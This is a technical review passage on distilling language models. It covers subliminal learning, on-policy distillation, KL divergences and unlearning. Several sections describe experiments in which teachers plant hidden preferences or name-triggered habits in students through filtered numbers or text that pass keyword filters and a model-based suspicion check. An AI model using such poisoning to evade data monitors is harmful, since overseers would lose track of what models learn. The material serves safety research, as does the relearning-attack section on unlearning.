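In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that those tokens change the student by transferring a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They measured the average change that the cat-loving instruction made to the teacher's activity, and the average change that fine-tuning made to the student's. These two changes became increasingly aligned during training.

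When the researchers removed the teacher's vector as the teacher wrote its numbers, but left the instruction in place, the student acquired almost no preference. Adding the vector to a teacher that had no instruction was enough to produce transfer. Resetting the student's activity along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

This account predicts which preferences transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vector did not make the original Qwen model name the animal, and the students didn't acquire those preferences either. The account may also explain why the effect depends on the model. A steering vector changes what a model writes about animals, but it also changes the model's numbers in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the text about animals and leaves the changes to the numbers.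 When the researchers tested whether each model's own vectors helped it predict another model's numbers, OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's.

Other evidence suggests that a single vector is not the whole explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students of a steered teacher imitated its steering vector, but students of a prompted teacher did not. Dubiński and colleagues transferred a skill that no simple instruction could elicit: the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network that maps four whole numbers to four others. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday instructions, with digits and task-related words filtered out.

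On new inputs, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A steering vector optimised for the task did about as well as the student on ordinary test inputs (39%), but on inputs outside the training range it explained only 11%, compared with 29% for the student. The skill transferred only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A student trained on the teacher's sampled tokens learned to answer with four whole numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

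Sampled tokens did transfer an existing ability in the same paper. A teacher trained to count letters was 95.2% accurate, and training a student on its answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Conditional habits can transfer too. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number sequences from that teacher answered in French to 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name and to none containing a man's name.

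The strength of these effects depends heavily on the training method. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can have. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

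Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this result in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more distinct sequences. The first-order argument does not predict this difference, because it does not cover how far the student moves before it has fitted the numbers. Many different weight changes can fit the same numbers, and Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple ones, which here include the teacher's preference.

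### Language models that share less

Most developers who distil one model into another don't start both from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much of the effect remains as the two models share less. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models with versions that differ only in random initialisation or training data. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal, then wrote number sequences for the student.

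Each student had a matching control that learned from numbers generated by an ordinary model. The table gives the share of students that assigned the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did, and those students' median gain over their own controls, in percentage points.

| Models | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|---|
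| Pythia | Pretrained weights | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initialisation, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not initialisation | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Pretrained weights | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initialisation, but not pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Pretraining text, but not initialisation | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, two sizes | Model family | 18% | 1.9 |
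| Pythia and OLMo | Similar tokenisers | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, so a shared start is not necessary, but transfer was much stronger between copies of the same pretrained model. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. The most important weights to share are therefore the ones the teacher had when it began to learn its preference. The models were small, with at most about a billion parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

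*Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues, 2025) reached a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. The study trained a very small transformer to predict two unrelated labels for short artificial sentences, one public and one private. Students then learned to match only its public outputs. A linear probe was used to predict the private label from each student's internal activity, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe was right 73.6% of the time for the student with the teacher's weights, and 62.0% and 63.3% for students with fresh random weights.

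The first student started as a copy of the trained teacher, so its activity already revealed the private label before distillation. Its score therefore shows only that distillation did not erase the information. The students with fresh weights still scored well above 50%, and one that also trained on different sentences reached 70.0%. A probe might partly predict the private label from the words of the sentence, so even these scores may not reflect learning from the teacher.

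The clearest transfer between model families came from ordinary text instead of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, told Google's Gemma 3 12B model to answer everyday questions concisely and imbue its answers with love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer that matched a long list of keywords. A second language model, which had been told the hidden target, then rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any answer it rated suspicious even once.

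Qwen, OLMo and Gemma students then named the target as their favourite leader, place or religion more often. Models from different families seemed about as susceptible as the model that wrote the data, and control students trained on clean data did not acquire the preferences. Some students came to prefer something related to the target instead. Those trained on the pro-Stalin answers often preferred Lenin, and those trained on the strictly filtered Catholic answers preferred Eastern Orthodoxy.

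These misses suggest that the answers carried meaning that any model could learn. The New York answers recommended public transport as a response to climate change, and the Stalin answers were full of talk of "forging ahead". In the discussion below *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a reader gave a stronger language model samples of the data and a description of the experiment, and it often guessed the hidden target. When the researchers asked a model to find the poison without that description, it identified one of three targets. The traces are therefore faint but detectable, and one commenter preferred to call the effect subtle generalisation. Blank and colleagues' vectors, by contrast, depend on patterns in numbers that have no meaning for another model.

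### When the outputs already describe the task

Starting a student from the teacher's initial weights did not increase its agreement with the teacher on CIFAR-100 test images (see the section on image classifiers). The conflict with the noise experiments largely disappears if a shared start matters only when the training signal contains little information about the task. A CIFAR-100 student trains directly on the class logits, so its class layer learns whatever assignment of classes it needs. The class layer in Brockers' students was never trained, so it had to be right from the beginning.

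The experiments allow a partial test of this explanation:

| Inputs | Outputs the student matched | Effect of a shared start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | Class logits | No additional agreement |
| Text without animal words | Probabilities of all tokens | No consistent advantage |
| Text without animal words | Probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens, animal names excluded | Some transfer between copies, almost none from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one |
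| Number prompts | Sampled numbers | Much stronger transfer between copies |
| Noise images | Auxiliary outputs | Transfer requires compatible output layers |

The second and third rows come from Tang and colleagues, who had students write continuations of ordinary text and match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The text never mentioned the target animal, but tokens related to it appeared among the teacher's ten likeliest more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. The student could learn the preference directly from these probabilities, whatever weights it started from. Removing 43 animal names from the loss took away much of this direct information, and transfer from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one then almost vanished. Some related words may have remained in the loss.

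The outputs that training compares therefore matter more than the inputs. If a student with a random class layer matches only auxiliary outputs, using real digits as inputs does not help, because the proof that its average accuracy is one in ten holds for any training inputs. The LASR Labs answers are a mixed case. The sampled text carried faint information about the preference, and a shared starting point again made little difference.

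This explanation does not cover every effect of a shared start. Stanton and colleagues' mixing experiment used ordinary images and class logits. A student that started close enough to the teacher's final weights became an almost exact copy, while one that started from unrelated weights did not. The distance between the shared starting point and the trained teacher therefore matters too. Their CIFAR-100 teacher had gone through a full training run from random weights, and we can conclude little from the first-order argument about so large a change. The owl-loving teacher differs from its student's starting point only by an instruction or a short fine-tuning run. The CIFAR-100 and number experiments differ in both distance and outputs, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes. Separating the two effects would require training the same students from the same starting points, once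 on class logits and once on auxiliary outputs, with teachers that have moved different distances.

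## Language models: which texts and which divergence

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, whereas in the image experiments a student's answer to one picture had no influence on the next picture. The input at each step is the prefix, meaning the prompt and all the tokens written so far, so a transfer set for language models is a collection of prefixes.

The simplest method is to have the teacher answer many prompts and train the student on every prefix of those answers. The student then never trains on a prefix that contains one of its own mistakes. When it later writes alone and picks a token that the teacher would almost never pick, it must continue from a prefix unlike those it trained on, and its low training loss does not predict what it will write next. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

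### How errors compound

If a student has a 1% chance at each token of straying from the kind of text it trained on, the chance that it never strays is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 100 tokens and about 0.7% over 500. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes this calculation as a familiar argument that token-by-token models must fail on long texts, and disputes that argument.

The damage from an error depends on whether the student can recover. With an error rate of 0.01 per token, a student that recovers immediately produces one bad token on average in a text of 100 tokens. If it never recovers, every later token is bad too. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the calculation for a text of H tokens and an error rate of ε. The first error comes at token t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and makes H − t + 1 tokens bad. Summing over t for H = 100 and ε = 0.01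 gives 37 bad tokens on average. For small ε, the sum is close to εH²/2, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad tokens. With ε = 0.001, the average rises from 4.9 bad tokens in a text of 100 to 18.8 in a text of 200. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query a deterministic expert in any state it reaches.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) nevertheless obtains a bound that need not grow with length. If a student learns from n example texts by a deterministic expert, its expected loss is at most of order

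R · ln(|Π|/δ) / n

where Π is a finite class of possible students that contains the expert, R is the most that a whole text can gain or lose, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The two results are compatible. If the expert may follow a different rule at every step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H, and so does R when every token counts, which brings back the factor H². A language model uses the same weights at every step, so its class does not grow in this way. But the bound assumes that the student fits the examples exactly. A student that gets a fraction ε of the training tokens wrong can lose as much as R·H·ε, which for ε = 0.01 and H = 100 is everything.

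Experiments suggest that real models lie between these extremes. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that language models did somewhat worse on prefixes they had generated, but that the gap did not widen as the prefixes got longer, because the models often recovered. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors do accumulate, and that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts existing text, does not capture this. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. If 5 tokens in a 100-token text each have a 1% error rate and the other 95 each have a 0.01% rate, the whole text is correct 94% of the time.

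A student that matches its teacher perfectly on the teacher's texts can still fail almost every time it generates its own. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves this for models that start from a fully blank text and fill in many positions at once. In a simplified version, the teacher writes only texts of 20 letters that are all a or all b. The student trains on such texts with some letters blanked out, so it never sees an a and a b together, and it matches the teacher exactly on every input it does see. When it generates a text, it starts with every position blank, and a and b are equally likely at each. If it fills each position with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance that it mixes the two letters in the first step is above 99%, and training did not constrain what it does with a mixed text.

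### On-policy distillation

One remedy is to let the student write the texts that it trains on. This is on-policy distillation, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the rule that chooses each action, here each token. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's texts is off-policy. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, traces the idea to DAgger, a 2010 imitation-learning algorithm in which the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. The company's version repeats four steps:

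1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher processes each answer and computes the probability it would have given to every token the student chose. The teacher writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass.
3. For each token, the training program subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. The difference is the token's penalty.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive penalties less likely and tokens with negative penalties more likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

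For example, if the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is ln 50, or 3.9. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the penalty is −0.47, which is a small reward. Each update uses only the token's own penalty and leaves out the token's effect on later tokens.

The penalty for each token depends on the text before it. In one of the company's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave high penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the reasoning before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole response a single grade.

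Thinking Machines compared the method with its alternatives on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table also includes the Qwen3 developers' earlier results, which the company set out to reproduce. Costs cover only the training after the starting point.

| Source | Training | AIME'24 score | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | Teacher's texts only (starting point) | 55.0% | – |
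| Qwen team | Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU hours |
| Qwen team | Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU hours |
| Thinking Machines | 400,000 prompts with teacher-written answers (starting point) | 60% | – |
| Thinking Machines | Extended to 2 million such prompts | about 70%, extrapolated | 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, plus 3.4 × 10²¹ for the teacher to write the answers |
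| Thinking Machines | Plus on-policy distillation | 70% | 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, including the teacher's |

The company's student had 8 billion parameters and reached 70% in about 150 training steps. On-policy distillation took about a ninth of the compute needed to train on more teacher-written texts if those texts already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them. Both ratios are rough because they rest on extrapolating a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million. They also assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the company used one with 8 billion parameters, which worked slightly better.

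In another experiment in the post, the researchers improved a model at mathematics with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used the method to transfer the improvement back to the original model. The student matched the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps. It also came close to that score when trained on 5,120 answers to a single prompt. In a further experiment, fine-tuning a chat model on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original chat model as the teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

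By 2026 the method was common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on texts the model itself wrote, guided by more than ten specialised teachers. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) name MiMo and GLM-5 as other models trained this way and describe how the method fails. They distilled two teachers with similar scores into the same 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student learned more from the teacher whose most likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. Its overlap with the other teacher caught up later in training, but its score did not. In successful runs, the overlap rose from 72% to 91%.

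### Forward and reverse KL

Averaged over the student's choices, the penalty in step 3 equals the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), where q is the student's distribution for the next token and p is the teacher's. Hinton's method uses the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q). Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher often writes. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, which heavily penalises writing tokens the teacher almost never writes.

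The difference is clearest when the teacher's distribution has two peaks and the student cannot reproduce it. Suppose the teacher begins a solution with one good method 49% of the time, with another good method 49% of the time, and with a useless step 2% of the time. Consider two imperfect students:

| Student | Good method A | Useless step | Good method B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
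| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Settled on one method | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both peaks, even though that student takes the useless step a third of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the student that has settled on one method. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two divergences move the student in nearly the same direction when it is close to the teacher, so the choice matters only when the student starts far away or is too small to match the teacher.

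Reverse KL can also fail to recover a peak that the student has lost. For forward KL, the slope with respect to the student's logit for token v is qᵥ − pᵥ, as in Hinton's loss at temperature 1. For reverse KL, it is qᵥ(log(qᵥ/pᵥ) − KL(q‖p)). Suppose the teacher gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the student gives one of them 0.001. For that token, the slope is −0.499 with forward KL and −0.007 with reverse KL, so reverse KL pushes its logit up about 70 times less strongly.

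Two-peaked distributions arise naturally when the student writes the text. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes how, after a reasoning error in the student's answer, the teacher's next-token distribution has one peak for tokens that begin a correction and another for tokens that continue the error. The correction dominates forward KL, while the wrong continuation dominates reverse KL.

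### Separating the texts from the divergence

Developers usually combine student-written texts with reverse KL, and teacher-written texts with forward KL. Comparing these two combinations therefore can't show whether the texts or the divergence made the difference. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested all four combinations. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

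The best student trained on its own texts averaged 72%, and the best one trained on the teacher's texts averaged 73%. Students trained with forward KL scored between 71% and 73% regardless of the texts and learning rate, while those trained with reverse KL scored between 35% and 72%. Student-written texts also did not protect abilities unrelated to the task, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. Scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a high one, with little difference between the two kinds of text.

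Student-written texts did help on a harder version of Countdown unseen in training, where accuracy was 10% to 15% higher with either divergence. They also affected incidental habits, such as the language of reasoning. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students adopted Spanish except those trained on their own texts with reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that English remains likely under the teacher's distribution after an English prefix, and reverse KL lets the student keep using it.

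*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about forward KL. When a 1.5-billion-parameter student was trained on its own texts and tested on AIME problems, training collapsed with forward KL, while reverse KL was stable and gave the best score. Answer length may explain part of the conflict. In the main experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the teacher's answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. In their test with answers averaging 622 tokens, student-written texts with reverse KL gave the highest accuracy at the lower learning rate, though they ran each condition only once. The evidence for on-policy distillation is therefore stronger for long reasoning than for short answers, as the compounding argument predicts.

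Long texts also make the teacher's guidance less reliable. Li and colleagues found that its quality declined toward the end of the student's answers, and that training instability began at later tokens and spread back to earlier ones. The teacher has to evaluate prefixes that it would never have generated, so exposure bias in effect now affects the teacher instead of the student.

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the student trains on a stored set of its own texts instead of writing new ones throughout training. This often worked better than full on-policy distillation, particularly when student and teacher had little overlap. In such pairs, the student's texts grew longer and stranger as training went on. Training on the whole stored texts also worked better than training on only their beginnings, so the later tokens were still useful for training.

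*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) measured how quickly stored texts go out of date. After 40 steps of on-policy training, the student had become less likely to produce 99% of the prefixes it had written at the start. But its average divergence from the teacher on those prefixes had only fallen from 0.774 to 0.448, so it still had much to learn from them.

### What the divergence does to entropy

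Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero for a model that is certain of the next token and ln k for one that considers k tokens equally likely. Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student trained with forward KL until its loss stops falling has, on average over its training data,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

A student trained to minimise the forward KL ends up with a distribution that is, on average, at least as spread out as the teacher's. At the end of training, scaling up all the student's logits z by the same small factor cannot change the loss, to first order, so the average of Σᵥ qᵥzᵥ must equal the average of Σᵥ pᵥzᵥ, where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. The student's entropy is log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ) − Σᵥ qᵥzᵥ, and its cross-entropy with the teacher is the same expression with p in place of q, so the two are equal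 on average. Cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, which can't be negative, so the student's average entropy is at least as high as the teacher's.

The spread-out student in the two-peaked example has an entropy of 1.10, which is the teacher's 0.78 plus the divergence of 0.32. The student concentrated on one method has an entropy of 0.20.

No equally general result exists for reverse KL. In Zucchet and Linderman's small simulated model, it lowered the student's entropy until the teacher became too hard to copy, and then raised it. In their language-model experiments, they distilled three sizes of Qwen3 chat model into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, using each divergence with both the teacher's texts and the student's own. Forward KL raised the student's average entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every case. Training on the student's own texts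 produced slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy associated with on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL and not from the student's own sampling. Each condition had a single run, but the pattern held for all three teachers.

Ordinary pretraining minimizes forward KL, with the unknown process that produced the text as the teacher. By the identity, a model's entropy should then equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two were nearly equal for the OLMo 2 and Pythia models, although the models had not fully converged.

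### Inputs beyond natural text

The teacher's and the student's texts are both natural inputs, meaning that a model would plausibly write them. The teacher also produces output probabilities for inputs that no one would write, and a student could train on those too, as Beyer's student models did with blended photographs. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, tested this on language models trained from random weights.

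A language model converts each token into a vector before its first layer, so it can take mixtures of tokens as input. Cai and colleagues tried three kinds. Adjacent blending merges two neighbouring tokens into one position, document blending mixes two unrelated texts position by position, and noise adds small random amounts of eight random tokens to each true one. Teacher and student received the same altered input, and the student minimised the forward KL from the teacher's prediction to its own. This stage usually took the first 30% to 50% of training, and the rest was ordinary distillation on normal text. The table shows how much each method lowered the loss on normal text compared with ordinary distillation throughout.

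| Altered inputs | Student with 135 million parameters | Student with 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent blending | 0.025 nats | 0.020 nats |
| Noise | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Document blending | 0.018 | 0.012 |

A reduction of 0.025 nats means the student gives the true next token about 2.5% more probability on average. This is small, but distillation had improved on ordinary training by only 0.017 nats at the smaller size. At the larger size, the best students' accuracy was also about one percentage point higher, averaged over seven benchmarks.

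The altered inputs have to remain informative. With little noise, the teacher's predictions barely changed and the student gained little. With too much, the teacher predicted badly and the student did worse than with standard distillation. The best amount differed between the two student sizes, and the researchers found it by trial. Replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones for both networks gained only 0.003 nats, probably because the teacher was then predicting the continuation of a different text.

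The gain required the teacher's predictions. Without a teacher, noise improved ordinary training by only 0.003 nats, and adjacent blending made it 0.03 nats worse. Neither softening the teacher's outputs on normal text to the same entropy nor starting with a weaker teacher reproduced the gain.

It is less clear that the students benefited from being compared with the teacher on new inputs. In one test, only the teacher received noise, and a student trained on normal text to match the teacher's noisy predictions still achieved about 90% of the gain. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that small noise should in theory also teach a student the slopes of the teacher's function, but these students' responses to noise were almost uncorrelated with the teacher's. Cai and colleagues suggest that noisy targets stop the student from fitting unreliable details of the teacher's predictions, but the differences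 in their tests of this explanation were about as large as those between random seeds.

These results support querying the teacher on more than natural text during part of training, at least for small models. They do not show that the student became a closer copy of its teacher, because Cai and colleagues measured how well it predicted real text, not how often it agreed with the teacher.

### Agreement and performance

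In language models, as in image classifiers, a student that performs better does not necessarily match its teacher more closely. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest students by up to 10% on average and the 7-billion-parameter ones by about 1.3%. They also calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the students' performance and how often they gave the same final answer as the teacher.

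On eight tests of common sense, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and none was statistically significant. On six sets of mathematics problems, all were negative, and two were significant, at −0.37 and −0.63. Similarity in written reasoning between student and teacher was no better at predicting performance. The similarity measure counts shared words and phrases, so it can miss the same argument worded differently, but a second measure based on meaning gave nearly the same ranking. Student size affected both agreement and the gain from distillation, so the correlations cannot show how closer copying would affect any one student.

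The teacher's signal matters despite the weak correlations. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits, one student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. Using a teacher that had not been fine-tuned on the task reduced student performance by up to 40%.

Li and colleagues found that, in one case, copying a better-scoring teacher made the student worse. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation from its own earlier version removed almost exactly that improvement. Distillation from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, did the same. The two teachers had learned from similar data and apparently gave nearly identical predictions on the student's texts. The student therefore moved toward those predictions, regardless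 of how well the teacher scored when it generated its own texts.

### The teacher's uncertainty

A student can match a teacher's usual answer and still be much more or less certain of it. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled GPT-2 into a smaller version on biomedical questions, using one sampled answer per question. They then sampled many answers from each model and found that the student's answers varied noticeably less in meaning than the teacher's.

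This need not contradict the result that forward KL raises entropy. Training on sampled tokens is forward KL on average, but the theorem compares the student with the targets it actually trained on. If the teacher answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, a single sample contains only one answer. A student that memorises it becomes certain, while a student that has to generalise from many similar questions may still learn the 60:40 split. Cui and Pei also measured variation between whole answers, which need not follow the entropy of single tokens.

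In a second experiment, 20 students had the same starting weights and received the same answers from the teacher. The students' answers varied more than the teacher's, but only negligibly. The direction of the change therefore depends on the setup, and both experiments used very small models.

A larger agent showed the same narrowing. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on records of Claude's work. The student used all the same kinds of action as Claude, but the entropy of its choices among them was 0.41 bits lower. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. That difference is too small to show that closer imitation made the student succeed.

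Sampling several answers per question is a simple way to pass on more of the teacher's uncertainty. In Cui and Pei's experiments, variation in the teacher's answers explained 7% of the variation in the students' answers when the students trained on one answer per question, and 14% when they trained on five. Weighting the teacher's and student's estimates by their reliability raised this to 15%, the same as for a model fine-tuned directly on the true answers.

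## Language models: equal outputs, unequal latent capabilities

Two language models can assign the same probabilities to every text and still differ in how quickly they learn something new. A latent capability is an ability that a model doesn't show in its outputs but recovers after a little further training. The experiments in the previous section could not detect latent capabilities because they measured only the students' text and predictions. Research on unlearning offers a direct test.

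### Unlearning and the oracle

Machine unlearning tries to remove a specific ability from a trained model and leave the rest intact. A developer might want a model that knows biology but can't help anyone make a weapon, particularly if the weights are public and anyone can fine-tune them. Most methods fine-tune the model on two small collections of text: a forget set that shows the unwanted ability and a retain set that shows what the model should keep.

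The standard of success is an oracle, a model trained from scratch on the same data with all the unwanted material filtered out. Developers rarely have one, because they would have to find all of that material and pay to repeat pretraining. But with small models, researchers can train an oracle and then train another model to match its outputs directly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this for two abilities in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

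| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Training of the full model | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | 1,000 steps on all four operations, mixed with English text |
| Training of the oracle | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps, with more English in place of multiplication and division |
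| Measure | Loss on new text | Accuracy on new problems |

### Two students of the same oracle

The oracle then served as the teacher for two students with the same architecture. One started from the weights of the full model, which had the unwanted ability, and the other, the fresh student, started from random weights. Both minimised the forward KL divergence from the oracle's predictions on a transfer set that included Korean text or multiplication and division problems. The oracle predicts Korean badly, so the student that started from the full model had to learn to do the same. The distillation loss fell to nearly zero for both students.

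Lee and colleagues then trained the oracle and both students on the removed ability for 500 steps, a procedure known as a relearning attack. The language attack used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the full model's original training data. They ran each attack at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and recorded the best result any rate had reached at each point.

The student that started from the full model recovered the ability quickly, while the fresh student recovered it about as slowly as the oracle did. This pattern held in the language and arithmetic experiments and at every learning rate. The students had the same teacher, transfer set and loss, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

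This result has to be compared with the oracle's, because the oracle never trained on multiplication or division but can also learn them during the attack. According to the LessWrong post that accompanies the paper, *distillation robustifies unlearning*, the attack raised the oracle's accuracy on these operations to 50%. The full model had scored about 87%. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives only 400 possible pairs, so a model can learn many of them in 500 steps. The evidence of latent capability is how much faster a model learns than the oracle.

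### Why equal outputs don't imply equal learning

As the theory section showed, networks with a small KL divergence between their outputs can have unrelated representations. Networks with equal outputs on every input can also respond differently to training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two weights, a and b. The model computes a·b·x for an input x that is either 1 or −1, and the attacker wants it to output x. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its slopes are (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b.

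Suppose one model has a = 0 and b = 1, and another has a = 0 and b = 0. Both output 0 for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. A gradient step of size 1 changes the first model's a from 0 to 1 and leaves b unchanged, which makes the model perfect. In the second model both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes its weights. Setting a to zero suppressed the first model's ability but left b at the value it needs.

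Something similar probably happens in a large network. A pretrained model represents Korean words and grammar in many layers, and a fairly small change during fine-tuning can stop these representations from affecting the outputs. Further training on Korean then only has to reverse that change. The fresh student never learned these representations, because it didn't need them to match the oracle's outputs. This explanation fits the curves, but Lee and colleagues did not examine the students' internal activity in these experiments.

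### Distilling a model with a suppressed ability

If outputs don't reveal latent capabilities, a student trained from scratch on those outputs shouldn't acquire them. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the oracle with a model whose ability they had merely suppressed. They used three unlearning methods:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
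- Entropy maximisation pushes the model's predictions on the forget set toward equal probability for every token.
- Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set toward a random direction.

Entropy maximisation raised the full model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to that of a model that gives every token the same probability. Its loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 86.75% to 1.25%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. These methods used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The suppressed models quickly regained the abilities when Lee and colleagues attacked them.

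They then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised student with the same architecture, using unlabelled pretraining text that still included the Korean or the multiplication and division. These students kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. A nearly uniform prediction on Korean text contains almost no information about Korean, so training only on such predictions does not lead a student to develop the latent ability its teacher still has.

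The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. The suppressed teacher still solved 6.75% of the multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 61.5%. Its student resisted relearning more than the teacher did, but much less than the oracle. Poor suppression in the teacher therefore limits how well distillation removes the capability.

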